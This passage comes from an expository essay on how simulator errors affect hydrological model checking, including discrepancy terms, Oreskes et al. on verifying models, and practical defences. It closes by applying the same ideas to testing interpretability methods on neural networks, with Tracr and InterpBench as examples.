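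A measurement may also not be a simple sum of the truth and an error, as when a satellite signal stops responding once the soil is very wet. *Nonparametric triple collocation* extends the theory to such cases by replacing variances and correlations with measures based on whole probability distributions.

### Errors built into the equations

Simulators also have *structural errors*, which come from missing or wrong equations. No choice of k gives the bucket a snowpack.

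The statisticians Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed including such errors explicitly when fitting a simulator to data:

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the adjustable parameters and ε for the measurement error. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is how much the real system still differs from the simulator when θ is set to its best values. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled it as a zero-mean Gaussian process, a random curve that averages zero and takes similar values under similar conditions. One of their examples was a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk.

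Leaving out the discrepancy term can bias a parameter estimate in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose a researcher weighs the water in a tank of soil, S, and measures how much drains in a day. If the true drainage is 0.05S − 0.0001S², 50 mm of water releases 2.25 mm and 100 mm releases 4 mm. Fitting the bucket's equation, kS, to many measurements at these two levels gives k = 0.041. More measurements narrow the error bar around 0.041 but never bring the estimate to 0.05. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, warn that ignoring discrepancy can produce this kind of biased and over-confident estimate.

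If a hybrid model learned the true k of 0.05 for this tank, its value would look wrong next to the fitted simulator's 0.041.

Including the discrepancy gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but it doesn't identify k by itself. k = 0.05 with δ = −0.0001S² fits the measurements just as well as k = 0.04 with δ = 0.01S − 0.0001S². In their own simple example, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan got correct predictions within the range of the data once they included a discrepancy term, but they recovered the true parameter values only when they also had realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. For the tank, knowing that the bucket's error is a negligible share of the drainage when there is little water in the soil would rule out k = 0.04.

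Hydrologists can't weigh a real catchment to find out how much water it stores. They can fit a discrepancy term to its flow because they have a gauge, but that term corrects the simulated flow and leaves the simulated storage unchanged.

### Can anyone verify a simulator?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, where every component is fixed and known, as in mathematics. A groundwater model is never closed. It requires the soil's permeability everywhere, but field workers measure it in only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's grid cells. The measurements also depend on further assumptions.

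When such a model makes a wrong prediction, the fault may therefore lie in its main hypothesis or in any of these additional assumptions. A correct prediction doesn't prove the model right, because different models can make the same prediction, and two errors in one model can cancel each other undetected. Oreskes and colleagues compare this with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the author at home doesn't show that it is raining.

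Hydrologists often tune a model on the first part of a record and "verify" it on the second. The model usually fails the second test, and they tune it again. Oreskes and colleagues call this second step a continuation of the calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that compared old forecasts with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately.

Modellers can reasonably reply that they don't need truth. Oreskes and colleagues quote de Marsily, Combes and Goblet, who wrote in 1992 that they would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". On this view, a simulator only has to be accurate enough for a stated purpose, and the National Academies' rule about naming the quantity, accuracy and conditions helps make that purpose precise. The terminology has never settled, though. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found validation described in the literature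 as essential, possible, impossible, and able to give only a negative result.

Oreskes and colleagues call the engineers' position commendably honest but ask who decides what is adequate. If a model of a nuclear waste site counts as adequate because it meets the regulations, someone still has to show that the regulations themselves are adequate.

The reply works well for river flow, because gauge measurements show how large the simulator's errors are. It works less well for stored water, because the simulator is used there to make up for missing measurements. The argument mostly does not apply to a check on simulated data, where all the data come from the simulator and S is the true store by construction. It does apply once someone extends the result to a real river.

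Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model by degrees, and that more varied evidence supports it better. They think models are most useful for challenging existing ideas and showing where to collect more data. A 40 mm disagreement between a network and a simulator is useful for both, even before anyone knows which is wrong.

### Practical defences

Using several simulators gives a scale for judging a mismatch. If four simulators put the late-summer store at 45, 70, 100 and 110 mm, a network's value of 60 mm is within their range, but a study that used only the third simulator would have reported a 40 mm error. The range is not a proper error bar, because the simulators may share a rain record or an equation and could then all be wrong in the same direction. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* reduces this risk by including a second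 VIC product that uses different weather data.

A researcher can also vary one simulator's parameters and keep every version that still matches the measured flow. Suppose values of k from 0.045 to 0.055 all fit acceptably. Under a steady 5 mm of rain a day, the bucket's store is then between 91 and 111 mm, so a network's value of 100 mm would agree with the simulator but 60 mm wouldn't. However, changing k can't add the 40 mm of water that never drains. The range will often be too narrow because it only accounts for errors in the parameters, not in the simulator's structure.

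A few direct measurements can be more useful than another simulator. They are most useful on days when the network and the simulator disagree. If the network's value for soil water is 60 mm, the simulator's is 100 mm, and several sensors at the right depth give about 65 mm with an error of 10 mm, the measurements clearly favour the network. Measurements from another wet week, when all three sources show full soil, would add almost nothing.

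Existing sensor records can help too. *Machine Learning for Land Modeling* (O, 2026) describes SoMoBench, a soil-moisture benchmark in preparation that turns daily readings from individual sensors into values for quarter-degree grid cells. O recommends such observation-based datasets as independent references. But according to a diagram in the slides, SoMoBench also uses ERA5's long-term mean for each cell. If that mean sets the average level, the benchmark is a good test of day-to-day changes but not an independent test of how much water the soil holds.

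### A useful quantity the simulator lacks

Suppose a network has a unit whose activation rises during long frosts and increases the predicted flow when rain follows. The unit might represent frozen soil, which absorbs less water. If the simulator has no variable for frozen soil, the unit will match none of its variables well, and a check that scores units only by how well they match will count it as noise.

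Wetzel and colleagues say that checking a network for an expected concept is usually easy, but finding a new one is very difficult. They add that networks trained on large, poorly understood datasets appear to learn some concepts that humans lack, which someone then has to translate into human terms.

A simulator can still help researchers work out what the unit represents. If the unit is high on days when the simulator predicts too little flow, it may correspond to a process that the simulator leaves out. The researcher can edit the unit to confirm that the network uses it, propose that it represents frozen soil, and add frozen soil to the simulator. If the new simulator predicts flow better on rivers that weren't used in any of these steps, and its frozen-soil variable matches the unit there, the interpretation has passed a serious test.

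The unit might instead compensate for a faulty input. Rain gauges catch too little snow in wind, for example, and a network could learn to add the missing water. That would improve the forecast, but the unit would track the gauge's error rather than conditions in the ground. Better flow predictions alone could not distinguish the two explanations, but soil temperature measurements could.

### Whether a person understands

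Wetzel and colleagues point out that feeling you understand something is different from understanding it. They say one sign of real understanding is being able to foresee a theory's consequences without working through the full derivation.

That suggests a variant of the simulatability test in which people predict what the river will do, rather than what the network will output, in new situations such as heavy rain on saturated soil. They make these predictions with or without the network's explanation. A simulator can generate the situations and, where it is reliable, the correct answers. The same explanation may help hydrologists make better predictions but be useless to farmers.

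### Domains without trusted equations

Nobody has equations for the intermediate steps a language model should take to summarise a contract or answer a question, so there is no simulator to compare its internal quantities with. As a substitute, interpretability researchers sometimes build networks whose internal algorithm they already know.

Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a researcher's short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might calculate what share of the letters so far are "x". Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's internal state. The researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the network and check whether the method finds those variables and the steps that connect them. Like the white box model check, this tests the method rather than any network that people use in practice.

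However, a method that succeeds on Tracr's compiled networks may fail on a trained one, because ordinary training tends to spread a quantity over many units and make different quantities overlap.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks that are trained instead of compiled, is meant to narrow this gap. During training, the researchers copy an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They penalise the network if its output differs from what the chosen algorithm would give after the same swap, or if parts that should play no role affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, and the algorithm is still known.

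The objection still partly holds, because the training pushed these networks towards an algorithm that a person had written down. A network trained only to predict text may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of, or a mixture of several. The light-tunnel experiment supports this concern, since contrastive learning worked on simulated images but failed on real ones that looked very similar. A method that can't find a known algorithm in a simple built network probably shouldn't be trusted on a large language model, but a method that can find it may still fail on the larger model.
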